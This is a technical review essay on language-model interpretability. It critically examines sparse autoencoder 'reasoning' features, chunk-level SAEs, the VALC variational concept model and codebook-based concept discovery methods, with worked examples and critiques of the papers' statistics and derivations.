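They took 1,000 snippets from a collection of reasoning texts and 1,000 from general web text, each at most 64 tokens long, and recorded every feature's highest activation in each snippet. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d, the difference between the two sets' average activations divided by the pooled standard deviation, and kept the top 100 as candidates.

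They did this for seven combinations of model and layter and two reasoning collections, hard mathematics problems and general questions. The candidates' average d ranged from 0.68 to 1.04, which counts as medium to large, but many candidates separated the texts poorly. When the researchers ranked Gemma-3-4B's features by AUC instead, the top 100 averaged only 0.67. Many candidates may therefore have failed to meet "activates reliably" before any further test. A feature for one kind of reasoning, such as noticing a mistake, would also be inactive on most reasoning snippets.

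For the injection test, they found the tokens that activated each candidate most strongly and inserted them into non-reasoning text. The simplest strategies put three tokens at the start, scattered them through the text or replaced random words with them. Other strategies inserted short phrases. The researchers compared 500 altered texts with 500 unaltered ones, again using Cohen's d, and classified each feature by the strategy with the largest effect. The last column combines the 1,400 candidates from the 14 main configurations:

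| Class | Effect of injection | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | d of 0.8 or more | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2 | 26% |

The classes also have significance thresholds, but with 500 texts on each side, any effect of the required size passes them.

Across 14 of the paper's 22 configurations, a few tokens activated 45% to 90% of the candidates. This is the paper's main figure, and it counts all three token-driven classes, including the weak one. The share with a large effect ranged from 23% to 66%. Of the other eight configurations, six cover three more models and two repeat one configuration with different ranking methods. In these eight, the share for all three classes combined ranged from 43% to 96%. In the two Gemma-2 models, however, only 1–8% of candidates showed a large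 effect, so strong dependence on a few tokens is not universal.

The average effect of injection across the main configurations was 0.97, slightly more than the candidates' average difference between reasoning and other text (0.89). So a few well-chosen tokens can shift a typical candidate's activation about as much as real reasoning does. Ma and colleagues say that in one configuration injection brought activation to the same level as in reasoning text. The means were close (550 and 558), but the medians were 69 and 144. They compared the altered texts only with unaltered ones, so we don't know how much three unrelated tokens would have changed activation.

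A token-driven feature can respond to more than one word. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found only 364 features dominated by a single word and its variants among the 294,912 SAE features of GPT2-Small, and 91% of the 364 were in the first layer.

### Counterexamples written by a language model

Injecting a few tokens can't rule out that a feature depends on a longer pattern, such as "First, I need to". Ma and colleagues therefore used the language model Gemini 3 Pro to analyze up to 20 context-dependent features per configuration, 248 in all. The model generated a hypothesis about what each feature detects from the feature's top tokens and some strongly activating texts. It then wrote five non-reasoning texts containing the suspected pattern and five paraphrases of reasoning texts with the pattern removed.

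A non-reasoning text counted as a false positive if it activated the feature at more than half of the feature's maximum activation on the reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The process ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early once it had found three errors of each kind. Gemini then gave a verdict based on all the evidence.

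It judged none of the 248 features genuine and was highly confident that 236 of them were responding to something else. It also rejected all 117 features it examined in the three additional models. Many features responded to first-person planning phrases or a formal academic style.

The stopping rule often fails even accurate features. A feature that responds correctly to 90% of such texts would still make at least three errors of each kind about 79% of the time over ten full rounds, or 50 texts of each kind. The speed of the failures is therefore better evidence than the verdicts. Of the 153 features whose round counts the paper reports, 75% failed within two rounds, which would happen to the 90% feature less than 1% of the time.

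Some of the counterexamples are also debatable. One supposedly non-reasoning text begins "To pack the fragile china securely, I need to wrap the plates separately", which is a simple plan. Another counterexample paraphrases a reasoning text that calculates 63 × 400 by multiplying by 4 and then by 100. The paraphrase omits the calculation and keeps only the point that patterns such as powers of ten make large multiplications simpler, so a genuine reasoning feature could reasonably stay inactive on it.

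One can also measure how often features fail to activate on ordinary paraphrases, instead of searching for paraphrases that make them fail. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, did this with 300 sentences and the model Gemma-3-27B. Features whose labels described content failed to activate on 7–15% of the English paraphrases, depending on the layer, and on 21–30% of the Serbian versions. This is a much better result for SAE features, but the selection favoured it, because Karne included only features that activated on both the English original and a Russian translation of the English paraphrase used in the test. The labels also concerned subjects such as "diseases and conditions", which may be easier to represent than a way of thinking.

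### Why a sparsity penalty favours the cue

Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason why an SAE might capture a cue but not the reasoning. In their model, the activation for a reasoning text has two parts. The first is the cue, a fixed direction with strength a, such as a direction for the word "wait". The second has typical length b and varies randomly over many other directions, which represent different ways of wording and arranging the same reasoning.

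The SAE has to reproduce the activation while paying a penalty λ for every unit of feature activation. Suppose it has one feature for each of these directions, and the directions are at right angles to one another. If x is the activation's coordinate along one direction, the best value for the matching feature is

feature value = sign(x) × max(|x| − λ/2, 0)

Every coordinate thus shrinks by λ/2, and any coordinate smaller than λ/2 disappears. If a = b = 1 and λ/2 = 0.5, the cue keeps a value of 0.5. If the variation covers 100 directions, its coordinates are typically about 0.1, so almost all disappear, even though together they are as large as the cue. With only four directions, the typical coordinate would be 0.5, and nearly a third would survive. By the theorem, for fixed λ and b, the expected squared size of the surviving variation falls exponentially as the number of directions grows.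 The researchers prove a similar result for SAEs that keep only a fixed number of the largest activations.

The result depends on the model's assumption that the cue is the only thing all reasoning texts share. If they also shared a direction for drawing an inference, that direction would be as stable as the cue, and the penalty would preserve it too. The theorem therefore shows how an SAE could lose reasoning, and experiments are needed to test whether this happens.

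### What the reasoning results leave open

Ma and colleagues also tried steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations while it answers questions. They took the top three candidates in one layer of Gemma-3-12B and added each feature's direction at twice its highest recorded activation.

| Feature | Accuracy on AIME (mathematics), from 26.7% | Accuracy on GPQA (science), from 37.9% |
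|---|---|---|
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The fall from 37.9% to 13.6% seems too large to fit the abstract's description of "minimal changes". GPQA questions have four options, so 13.6% is well below the 25% expected from guessing, and the steered model may often have failed to give a usable answer. The experiment didn't include a random direction of the same length for comparison, so we can't tell whether these features matter or whether any push of this size would lower accuracy as much. The researchers put little weight on steering. A feature that makes the model write "wait" more often could change its answers without representing any reasoning.

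The criteria are strict enough to reject a feature that responds to both a word such as "therefore" and the real inference it often marks. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that such mixed features may exist. They also judged features one at a time, so their results do not rule out reasoning that is spread over many features. The results are strong evidence against naming a single feature "reasoning" because it is more active on reasoning text, but weak evidence about whether the model represents reasoning at all.

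### Training on passages instead of tokens

If an SAE favours words because it has to reproduce every token, training it on longer stretches of text might help. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Beyond Token Scale* by averaging the model's activations over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and training three kinds of SAE on the averages. Mean-Chunk reconstructs a chunk's own average. Cross-Chunk predicts the average of a neighbouring chunk in the same document, which should reward information about the shared subject more than exact wording. Joint-Chunk does both.

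*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) uses whole reasoning steps in a similar way. It reports that token-level features could not predict most properties of a step, but step-level features contained much of that information.

Wang and colleagues compared their designs with two token-level SAEs, BatchTopK and Temporal, which they trained on the same text and layer of Qwen3.5-9B. Temporal also encourages neighbouring tokens to share features. They chose one feature from each SAE for each of five kinds of reasoning, including planning and backtracking (revising a choice after meeting an obstacle). They set each feature's detection cutoff so that at most 5% of ordinary documents exceeded it.

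For each kind of reasoning, a language model then wrote two controls for each of 100 held-out passages. The cue-free control kept the reasoning but avoided the words typical of it, while the cue-only control used those words without the reasoning. For backtracking, the paper's cue-free example is "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", and its cue-only example is "Please wait by the entrance".

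Mean-Chunk's feature detected backtracking in 66% of the cue-free passages, while the token-level features detected it in under 5%, no more than the cutoff allowed for unrelated documents. In a separate check of 1,000 random features per SAE, a language model judged that 34.8% of Mean-Chunk's features and 17.2% of BatchTopK's represented a high-level concept that no simple rule about wording could explain.

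The results for all five kinds of reasoning are more modest. Wang and colleagues average the share of cue-free passages that a feature detects and the share of cue-only passages that it rejects. BatchTopK scored 46.6%, Temporal 25.9%, and three versions of Joint-Chunk between 59.2% and 64.0%. A feature that never activates would score 50%, since it would detect nothing and reject everything. BatchTopK did slightly worse than that, and Joint-Chunk did only moderately better. Temporal's score means that its features activated on cue-only passages 48 percentage points more often than on cue-free ones.

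The controls are also biased towards the chunk-level designs. The cue-only passages had to contain words that activated the BatchTopK and Temporal features, and the cue-free passages had to avoid those words. No equivalent passages targeted the words or phrases that activate the chunk-level features. Wang and colleagues reply that people need to find reasoning without the usual words in practice. That justifies the cue-free passages, but a fair cue-only test would include words that activate each method's features.

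The scoring method also affects the results. When the researchers averaged BatchTopK's feature activations over 128-token chunks and reset the cutoffs, its detection of the original backtracking passages fell by 31 points and its rejection of the cue-only ones rose by 24.

A retrieval test avoids having to choose whose words to use. Given one passage, the task was to find another from the same document among 749 candidates, when the two shared few words. Cross-Chunk ranked the right passage in its top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for Temporal. This is good evidence that Cross-Chunk's features capture more than vocabulary, although it was trained on a similar task, predicting a neighbouring passage.

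Averaging is less useful for short texts because even the shortest chunk is about three times as long as the eleven-token film review used earlier, and a chunk-level feature does not show which words in the chunk activated it. The averaged activation also keeps traces of the words, so chunk-level features need the same tests for word cues as token-level ones.

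## Learning concepts without labels: variational models

Variational Language Concepts (VALC), unlike a sparse autoencoder, assumes that the words of a text fall into groups and that each text mixes a few of these groups. This idea comes from topic models, which researchers used to sort large document collections long before BERT.

### From topic models to VALC

The best-known topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan published in 2003. A topic in LDA is a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. One topic might give high probabilities to "goal" and "coach", another to "bank" and "shares". LDA treats each document as if a random process had produced it. The process first draws a mix of topics, such as 70% sport and 30% finance. For each word, it then picks a topic according to the mix, and a word according to that topic's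 probabilities.

People don't write this way, but an algorithm can work backwards from the actual documents, looking for the topics and mixes that make them most probable. Words that often appear in the same documents tend to end up in the same topic. A person then names each topic from its top words.

LDA works from word counts alone, so it describes the texts and not the classifier that processes them. It also treats "moving" the same way in "a moving film" and "a moving van". Wang, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Language Concepts for Interpreting Foundation Language Models*, therefore replaced the words with a language model's contextual embeddings. In VALC, a concept k is a Gaussian distribution, which one can picture as a cloud of points in activation space. The cloud has a centre μₖ and a covariance Σₖ, which describes its size and shape. With K concepts, the process for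 each document is:

1. Draw a concept mix θ, which is a list of K shares that add up to 1, from a Dirichlet distribution (a distribution over such mixes) with parameters α.
2. For each word j, draw a concept zⱼ with the probabilities in θ.
3. Draw the word's contextual embedding eⱼ from the Gaussian of that concept.

In LDA a word that occurs twice counts twice. VALC can also give a word a fractional count, which depends on how much attention the CLS token pays to it in the last layer, averaged over the attention heads. If aⱼ is the attention to word j in a text of J words, one version of the count is

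wⱼ = J × aⱼ / (a₁ + … + a_J)

Attention weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 in a five-word text would become counts of 2, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. A second version multiplies the weights by a fixed length, and a third gives every word a count of 1.

Wang and colleagues observe that words such as "the" get little attention, so VALC doesn't need the list of stop words that topic models usually require. They also prove that concepts learned with attention-based counts fit the content words at least as well as concepts learned with equal counts. But the proof assumes most of what one would want to establish, that attention gives content words at least an equal share and stop words at most an equal share. Their experiments don't compare the three versions.

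*Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) derives the SAE training objective as a search for the most probable explanation of an embedding under a topic model with Gaussian topics. In that model, an embedding is the sum of several draws plus noise. VALC instead treats each word's embedding as a single draw, so every word belongs to one concept, and the only uncertainty is which one.

### The evidence lower bound

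To explain a text, VALC must infer the mix θ and the concept of each word from the embeddings. Inferring them exactly would require considering every combination of concepts. With 100 concepts, even a six-word text has 100⁶ combinations, or a trillion.

Variational inference replaces the exact posterior with a simpler distribution q. For each document, q has a Dirichlet distribution over the mix of concepts, with parameters γ, and a separate list of concept probabilities φⱼ for each word j. Roughly, γₖ is the number of the document's words that belong to concept k, and φⱼₖ is the probability that word j came from concept k.

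The algorithm adjusts γ and φ to raise the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

L = E[log p(θ | α)] + Σⱼ E[log p(zⱼ | θ)] + Σⱼ E[log p(eⱼ | zⱼ)] − E[log q(θ)] − Σⱼ E[log q(zⱼ)]

Here E is the average over q. The terms are easiest to read in groups:

- **First and fourth terms:** Together they are minus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the inferred mix and the prior. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is never negative. This pair keeps the mix close to what α leads one to expect.
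- **Second and fifth terms:** These do the same for the words. They penalise assigning a word to a concept that is rare in the document.
- **Third term:** This rewards a good fit, and is high when the embeddings lie where their concepts' Gaussians are dense.

If every word has a count of 1, the log probability of the embeddings equals L plus the KL divergence between q and the exact posterior. Because KL divergence is never negative, L is then a lower bound on the log probability.

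### One update by hand

Setting the derivatives to zero gives two rules, which the algorithm applies in turn:

φⱼₖ ∝ |Σₖ|^(−1/2) × exp[ψ(γₖ) − ψ(γ₁ + … + γ_K) − ½ (eⱼ − μₖ)ᵀ Σₖ⁻¹ (eⱼ − μₖ)]

γₖ = αₖ + Σⱼ wⱼ φⱼₖ

The digamma function ψ grows roughly like a logarithm, and the difference between the two ψ terms is the expected logarithm of concept k's share. The last part of the first rule is a squared distance, scaled by the shape of the cloud. (The paper's version of this rule also has a factor wⱼ in front, but it is the same for all concepts and disappears when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1.)

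In a one-dimensional example, two concepts have means 0 and 4, each with a variance of 1. The document's current parameters are γ = (3, 1), so most of its words belong to the first concept. One word has an embedding of 2.3.

| | Concept 1 (mean 0) | Concept 2 (mean 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance from the word | 5.29 | 2.89 |
| Minus half the squared distance | −2.645 | −1.445 |
| ψ(γₖ) | 0.923 | −0.577 |
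| Sum of the last two rows | −1.722 | −2.022 |
| Exponential of the sum | 0.179 | 0.132 |
| Probability φ | 0.57 | 0.43 |

The table leaves out ψ(4), which is the same for both concepts. The word lies closer to the second concept, and distance alone would give probabilities of 0.23 and 0.77, but the rest of the document makes the first concept slightly more likely. The word belongs to only one of the two concepts, so 57% is the probability that it belongs to the first, not how much of the word is about that concept.

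In a real layer, the distance is a sum over 768 coordinates, so two concepts can easily differ by dozens in the distance row. A document term of 1.5, as in this example, would then make no difference.

### Where the word counts belong

The ELBO that Wang and colleagues print applies the word count only to the third term, by raising the Gaussian density to the power wⱼ. The printed update rules do not follow from that formula. Collecting the parts that contain φⱼₖ and setting the derivative to zero would give

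φⱼₖ ∝ exp[ψ(γₖ) − ψ(γ₁ + … + γ_K)] × N(eⱼ; μₖ, Σₖ)^wⱼ

where N is the Gaussian density. The count would multiply the distance, so a word with a lot of attention would depend less on the rest of its document. If the word at 2.3 had a count of 2, its probabilities would be 0.29 and 0.71 instead of 0.57 and 0.43. The count would also disappear from the rule for γ, which would become αₖ + Σⱼ φⱼₖ.

The printed rules do follow if the count multiplies all three word-level terms. Word j then contributes

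wⱼ × Σₖ φⱼₖ [ψ(γₖ) − ψ(γ₁ + … + γ_K) + log N(eⱼ; μₖ, Σₖ) − log φⱼₖ]

With wⱼ outside the sum, the best φⱼ is the same for every positive count, which gives the first printed rule. The terms that contain γ now include wⱼφⱼₖ instead of φⱼₖ, which gives the second rule. A word with a count of 2 has the same effect as two identical words. This is a sensible model, so the mistake is probably in the written objective, not the algorithm.

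### The learning loop

So far the concepts themselves have stayed fixed. VALC learns them by alternating between documents and concepts:

1. Start with initial values for the means, the covariances, γ and φ.
2. For each document, update φ and γ with the two rules above.
3. Move each concept's mean to the weighted average of all word embeddings, where word j of a document has the weight wⱼφⱼₖ. Compute the covariance with the same weights.
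4. Repeat. Wang and colleagues found that about three passes through the data were enough.

In the example, suppose the word at 2.3 has a count of 2, so its weight in the second concept is 2 × 0.43, or about 0.85. If the only other word in that concept is at 4.1 with a weight of 1, the new mean is (0.85 × 2.3 + 4.1) / 1.85 = 3.27.

The covariances are harder to estimate. Each is a table of 768 by 768 numbers, and one of the paper's datasets, M10, has only about 49,000 words, or fewer than 500 on average for each of 100 concepts. A covariance estimated from fewer words than coordinates has zero variance in some directions, so it has no inverse, which the formula for φ needs. The researchers therefore add a prior distribution that fills in the missing directions. On M10, much of each cloud's shape must come from this prior rather than from BERT.

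### What "optimal" means here

The paper's abstract states that VALC "finds the optimal language concepts" to interpret a model's predictions. The claim depends on a definition of a conceptual interpretation with four properties:

- **Multi-level structure:** There are variables for the dataset, for each document and for each word.
- **Normalisation:** The concept shares of a document or a word add up to 1.
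- **Additivity:** One can add a concept's mean to an embedding or subtract it, which VALC uses to edit predictions.
- **Mutual information maximisation:** The concepts preserve as much information about the embeddings as possible.

The first two follow from the form of the model, so any topic model of this kind would have them, even with random concepts. Additivity is also easy to satisfy, because any two vectors of the same length can be added. The researchers chose the list themselves. *Probabilistic Conceptual Explainers* (Wang, Tan and Wang, 2024) proposes five requirements for a related model that explains image classifiers: faithfulness, stability, sparsity, multi-level structure and parsimony. Only multi-level structure is on both lists.

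That leaves mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The theorem is

L ≤ I(e; θ, z) − H(e)

where I is the mutual information between a document's embeddings and its concepts, and H(e) is the entropy of the embeddings, which does not depend on the concepts. Wang and colleagues conclude that maximising L is equivalent to maximising the mutual information. This does not follow. Suppose one set of concepts has a lower bound of 2 and a true value of 10, and another has a lower bound of 5 and a true value of 6. The algorithm would prefer the second set, which preserves less information. The update rules may also stop at a local maximum of L that depends on the starting values.

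The proof also relies on a KL divergence being non-negative, which holds only for proper probability densities. A Gaussian density raised to a power other than 1 generally isn't a proper density, so the proof covers the version with equal counts but not the version with attention-based counts, which the paper recommends.

Even a maximum would guarantee less than "optimal" suggests. A choice among 100 concepts can carry at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of information about a word's embedding. More importantly, the theorem covers only the embeddings, not the predictions, so concepts that preserve the embeddings well could still be irrelevant to the label.

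### What does the 89.8% predict?

The researchers tested VALC with 100 concepts on newsgroup posts (20 Newsgroups), short scientific texts (M10) and news articles (BBC News). They measured faithfulness as the accuracy of a logistic regression trained on the inferred concepts. They applied the attribution methods SHAP and LIME to the coordinates of the CLS embedding. BERTopic and CETopic cluster BERT's embeddings of whole texts.

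| | 20 Newsgroups | M10 | BBC News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 16,309 | 8,355 | 2,225 |
| Labels | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Average words per document | 48 | 5.9 | 120 |
| Accuracy of BERT, only the head trained | 51.26% | 69.74% | 93.72% |
| Accuracy of BERT, fully fine-tuned | 64.38% | 82.54% | 97.76% |
| Faithfulness, SHAP and LIME | 5.8% | 13.9% | 22.9% |
| Faithfulness, BERTopic | 17.2% | 87.6% | 64.6% |
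| Faithfulness, CETopic | 79.2% | 96.4% | 100.0% |
| Faithfulness, VALC | 89.8% | 99.5% | 100.0% |

The paper does not specify what the logistic regression predicts. The target can hardly be the correct label of unseen texts, because then a simple classifier given only VALC's concepts would beat a fully fine-tuned BERT by 25 percentage points on 20 Newsgroups and by 17 on M10. Another of the paper's experiments is also evidence against this reading. Adding the concept mix θ to the CLS embedding raised classification accuracy on the newsgroup posts only from 51.26% to 51.74%, but the gain should have been far larger if θ alone allowed 89.8%.

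The target might be the correct labels of the same texts used to fit the regression. This would be consistent with the researchers' comment that BBC News has less data, "making it easier to achieve a high faithfulness score", because less data makes the training texts easier to fit but usually makes new texts harder to predict.

The target might instead be the classifier's own predictions, which would fit the word "faithfulness" best. Then one could predict nine out of ten of the classifier's decisions on newsgroup posts from VALC's concepts. Like the completeness score of Yeh and colleagues, though, this would not show that the classifier uses the concepts.

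Under any of these readings, the comparison with the clustering methods favours VALC. Clustering puts each text in a single group, so the regression can do little more than choose one label per group, whereas VALC gives it 100 fractional shares for each text. CETopic still comes close to VALC on M10 and equals it on BBC News.

A more basic reason to doubt that these concepts explain the classifier is that VALC learns from BERT's embeddings and attention weights and does not use the classification head. In the accuracy experiments, the researchers kept BERT fixed and trained only the head, so VALC would give exactly the same explanations for a second head trained to sort the same posts by politeness. The word embeddings also seem to come from BERT's final layer. If so, the head never receives them, because it uses only the CLS embedding, which the final layer computes from the previous layer's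 vectors.

### Are these more than word topics?

Wang and colleagues illustrate VALC with individual texts from M10. BERT correctly assigned one to computer science, and VALC attributes this to the word "kernel", which belongs to a concept they call data analysis. BERT assigned another to agriculture, but the correct label was petroleum chemistry. VALC attributes the mistake to the word "air", which belongs to a concept they call farming.

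An ordinary topic model could have produced both explanations. "Kernel" is a common term in machine learning, and LDA could easily group it with "sampling" and "similarity", as VALC does. Contextual embeddings should make a difference when a word has several meanings, but the paper doesn't report a case that would show this, such as whether VALC assigns "kernel" to farming in a text about maize. M10 also provides very little context, with an average of 5.9 words per document.

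The "air" example suggests that context had little effect, since the word was assigned to the farming concept although the text was about petroleum chemistry. The researchers did not remove or replace "air" to see whether BERT's prediction changed, so the word may not have caused the error. The kinds of test described earlier for word cues would apply here unchanged.

The names of the concepts are also uncertain. The top words of the farming concept include "term", "summer" and "heating". The paper calls Concept 20 in a dataset of sentence pairs "government" in one place and says it is mostly about policing in another. The researchers chose the top words by averaging each word's embeddings over the whole dataset and listing the words closest to the concept's mean. This averaging removes the context that distinguishes VALC from a word-based model.

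Some of VALC's concepts differ from what LDA would find. One learned from another set of sentence pairs contains "mozart", "spielberg", "einstein" and "hilton". These names rarely appear in the same texts, so a model based on shared documents would be unlikely to group them, but BERT represents them similarly. VALC can thus find groups of words that play the same role, though a table of fixed word vectors could probably do so too.

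Topics are least convincing as explanations for tasks that compare two sentences. In one example, BERT correctly decides that two sentences are paraphrases, and VALC's explanation is that both contain words about politics. Two sentences about politics can also contradict each other. In a task that scores similarity from 0 to 5, VALC explains a prediction of 0.118 with the concepts "household and daily life" and "tools", and one of 4.672 with "national security". Two sentences about security could also deserve a low score. These concepts identify the subject of the sentences but leave out the relation between them, which the classifier has to judge.

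### Replacing clouds with codes

*Explicit Bayesian Inference to Uncover the Latent Themes of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a variational topic model to infer latent topics at each step as a language model generates text. For classifiers, two later methods still group contextual embeddings but replace the Gaussian clouds with a codebook, a fixed number of learned vectors. They assign each token exactly one of these vectors.

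The first is CLVQ-VAE, a cross-layer vector-quantized variational autoencoder, which Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, introduced. It works between two layers of a language model, such as layers 8 and 12 of BERT:

1. An encoder takes a token's activation from the lower layer and changes it slightly. At least half of the result is always the original activation.
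2. A quantizer replaces the result with the nearest of 400 codebook vectors.
3. A decoder, itself a small transformer, uses the codes of the whole text to predict the activations in the higher layer.

Training minimises the squared error of this prediction, plus 0.1 times the squared distance between the encoder's output and its code. Each codebook vector moves towards a running average of the outputs assigned to it. This resembles VALC's update of the means, except that each weight is 0 or 1 and the update does not use attention.

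Despite its name, CLVQ-VAE has no concept mix for a document and no variational lower bound. Each word gets the nearest code, so with codes at 0 and 4, a word at 2.3 gets the second. The rest of the document can affect this choice only through the word's embedding. During training, the quantizer instead samples from the five nearest codes, favouring closer ones, to keep more of the codebook in use. In this example, it would choose the second code 92% of the time.

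The decoder receives the encoder's unquantized output as well as the codes, so the codes don't have to carry everything the decoder needs. Garg and colleagues argue that this lets the codes specialise in high-level concepts. In their comparison, the extra input made the codes more distinct from one another in eight of nine settings.

### Does the same word get different codes?

CLVQ-VAE provides the kind of evidence on context that VALC lacked. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned for sentiment gave the word "entertainment" one code in negative film reviews and another in positive ones. Negative reviews account for 91% of the first code's tokens, and positive reviews for 97% of the second's. Across four language models and three datasets, the most frequent code differed between labels for 28% to 76% of content words.

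These codes clearly depend on more than the word, but they may capture something simpler than a concept. A model fine-tuned for sentiment can encode its prediction in all the tokens of a review, so the code for "entertainment" may only indicate that the word is in a negative review. Using such a code to explain a negative prediction would be circular. Some differences between labels will also arise by chance, because there are 400 codes and a word could be included with only ten occurrences. The paper gives a random baseline for how strongly codes favour one label, but not for this percentage.

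A comparison of whole sentences supports the same conclusion. For RoBERTa, among sentence pairs that shared some vocabulary, the codes of pairs with the same label overlapped 2.1 to 7.6 times as much as those of pairs with different labels. For LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, which the researchers did not fine-tune, the ratio was only 1.05 to 1.47.

### Removing a code from the text's vector

To test faithfulness, Garg and colleagues find the word with the greatest influence on the prediction, look up its code, and remove that code's direction from the vector that represents the whole text. They then measure how well a separately trained probe still classifies the text, counting lower accuracy as better. CLVQ-VAE produced the lowest accuracy in five of the 12 settings, a clustering method in three, a single-layer version of CLVQ-VAE in two, and two kinds of SAE in one each.

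The most dramatic result was for RoBERTa on film reviews, where the probe's accuracy fell from 88% to 6%. There are only two labels, so a probe with no information about sentiment would still be right about half the time. The removal therefore reversed the information instead of deleting it, perhaps because it pushed the vector into a region outside the probe's training data. With four news topics, accuracy fell to 10%, also below the 25% expected from guessing.

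As a control, the researchers removed a different code used elsewhere in the dataset. Accuracy on the film reviews fell only to 62%, and removing the text's own code had a larger effect in eight of nine settings. This is somewhat reassuring, but they favored distant codes when choosing which others to remove, which makes a difference more likely. The test also measures what the probe can detect at the lower layer, not what the language model predicts.

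The cross-layer design often made little difference. CLVQ-VAE did better than its single-layer version in nine of 12 settings, but by less than half a percentage point in three of those nine.

The human study is easier to interpret. Fourteen people saw word clouds for 19 film-review sentences, but not the sentences themselves, and guessed whether the model had predicted positive or negative sentiment. They were right 78% of the time with CLVQ-VAE and 54% with clustering. The model had misclassified about half of the sentences, so participants could not succeed just by recognising the true sentiment. They agreed with one another almost perfectly, which suggests that the clouds for about four of the 19 sentences clearly indicated the opposite of the model's prediction.

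The differences were smaller when language models acted as judges. On a scale from 1 (poor) to 3 (good), CLVQ-VAE's concepts averaged 1.89, and those of the other methods averaged between 1.68 and 1.82.

### Vector Quantized Latent Concepts

The same research group simplified the approach a year later in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026). The method uses only the last layer and trains a small feed-forward decoder to reconstruct the original activation from the code alone. It always assigns a token the nearest code, and if a code stays unused for 100 training steps, it moves that code to a token that the codebook represents badly. After training, each concept's vector is the average of all the encoded tokens with that code.

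The main advantage of the codebook method is scale. Hierarchical clustering, which the group had used in earlier work, compares every token with every other. For 200,000 tokens that is 20 billion pairs, and it needed 229 GB of memory. The codebook method processed 500,000 tokens in about nine minutes with 2.5 GB. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, took seven minutes and 17.5 GB. The codebook method uses less memory mostly because it handles the tokens in small batches. Some versions of K-means do this too, but the comparison did not include one.

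Yu and colleagues measure faithfulness by removing the concept's direction from the vector on which the model bases its decision and recording how much the model's confidence changes. They don't need a separate probe because they use the model's own confidence.

| Model and dataset | Codebook | K-means | Hierarchical clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, news (4 labels) | 0.726 | 0.718 | 0.722 |
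| RoBERTa, film reviews (2 labels) | 0.493 | 0.499 | 0.484 |
| RoBERTa, toxicity (2 labels) | 0.466 | 0.483 | 0.481 |
| LLaMA, news | 0.028 | 0.010 | 0.026 |
| LLaMA, film reviews | 0.060 | 0.023 | 0.041 |
| LLaMA, toxicity | 0.123 | 0.050 | 0.080 |
| Qwen, news | 0.195 | 0.203 | 0.196 |
| Qwen, film reviews | 0.090 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Qwen, toxicity | 0.168 | 0.157 | 0.167 |

The codebook method has the largest effect in six of the nine cases, and its lead is clearest for LLaMA. The three methods have similar effects on RoBERTa. Each changes confidence by close to the amount expected if it fell from nearly 1 to the level of guessing, which is about 0.75 with four labels and 0.5 with two.

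This may have little to do with the quality of the concepts. A concept vector from clustering is an average of similar activations, so it points in nearly the same direction as each of them. If the cosine similarity between an activation and the average is 0.95, removing the average's direction eliminates 0.95², or about 90%, of the activation's squared length. Almost any tight cluster would pass such a test. The codebook vectors should behave similarly if the encoder changes the activations only slightly.

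Three language models also ranked the codebook's explanations highest in eight of 12 settings. Many of the codebook's concepts are more specific than the labels, though still recognisable as word topics. For news articles, the codebook trained on Qwen has separate concepts for baseball players, football clubs, cancer treatment and telecommunications.

A comparison with SAEs had mixed results. In a newer Qwen model, removing a codebook concept changed confidence by 0.30 to 0.44, while removing the average activation of the tokens that share a text's strongest SAE feature changed it by 0.06 to 0.34. But when the researchers switched off the five strongest SAE features directly, the effect on toxicity predictions was slightly larger than the codebook's (0.33 against 0.30). In Gemma-3-4B, switching off SAE features also had a slightly larger effect on news topic predictions (0.23 against 0.18).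 The SAEs were general-purpose and trained in advance, whereas the codebook learned from texts for the task being tested.

The user still has to choose the number of concepts. For RoBERTa on news, the confidence changes were 0.720, 0.729 and 0.712 with 200, 400 and 800 codes. Differences this small give little reason to believe that the layer contains 400 concepts rather than 200 or 800.

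## Changing a prediction by editing concepts

Garg, Yu and their colleagues removed concept vectors to measure how much a classifier's accuracy or confidence fell. Wang and colleagues, who introduced VALC, also subtracted concept vectors from activations, but to correct the classifier's mistakes. They treated a larger gain in accuracy as a sign of better concepts.

### What the edit changes

Yang and colleagues describe VALC as "enabling neuron editing in the concept space". VALC changes only the activation vector that the network has computed for one text. It doesn't change the network's weights, so the edit has no effect on the next text.

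Switching off a neuron sets one coordinate to zero or to its average, usually for every text. Subtracting a concept's mean normally changes all 768 coordinates, most of them slightly. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) mention FIND, a 2020 tool for text classifiers that lets users choose neurons to remove and then fine-tunes the model.

Changing the weights is different because the change applies to every later input. Yuksekgonul and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that other researchers altered to treat a snowy road as a road. They call a change to the model's general behaviour global and a change to a single prediction local, so VALC's edits are local.

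### Subtracting a concept from one text

VALC has already learned a mean vector μₖ for each of its K concepts. To edit a text, the algorithm does the following:

1. Compute the text's CLS embedding c.
2. Find the shares x₁, …, x_K that bring the mix x₁μ₁ + … + x_Kμ_K as close as possible to c. No share may be negative, and they must add up to 1.
3. For each concept k, compute the edited embedding c − ω xₖ μₖ, where ω is a fixed factor that sets the strength of the edit.
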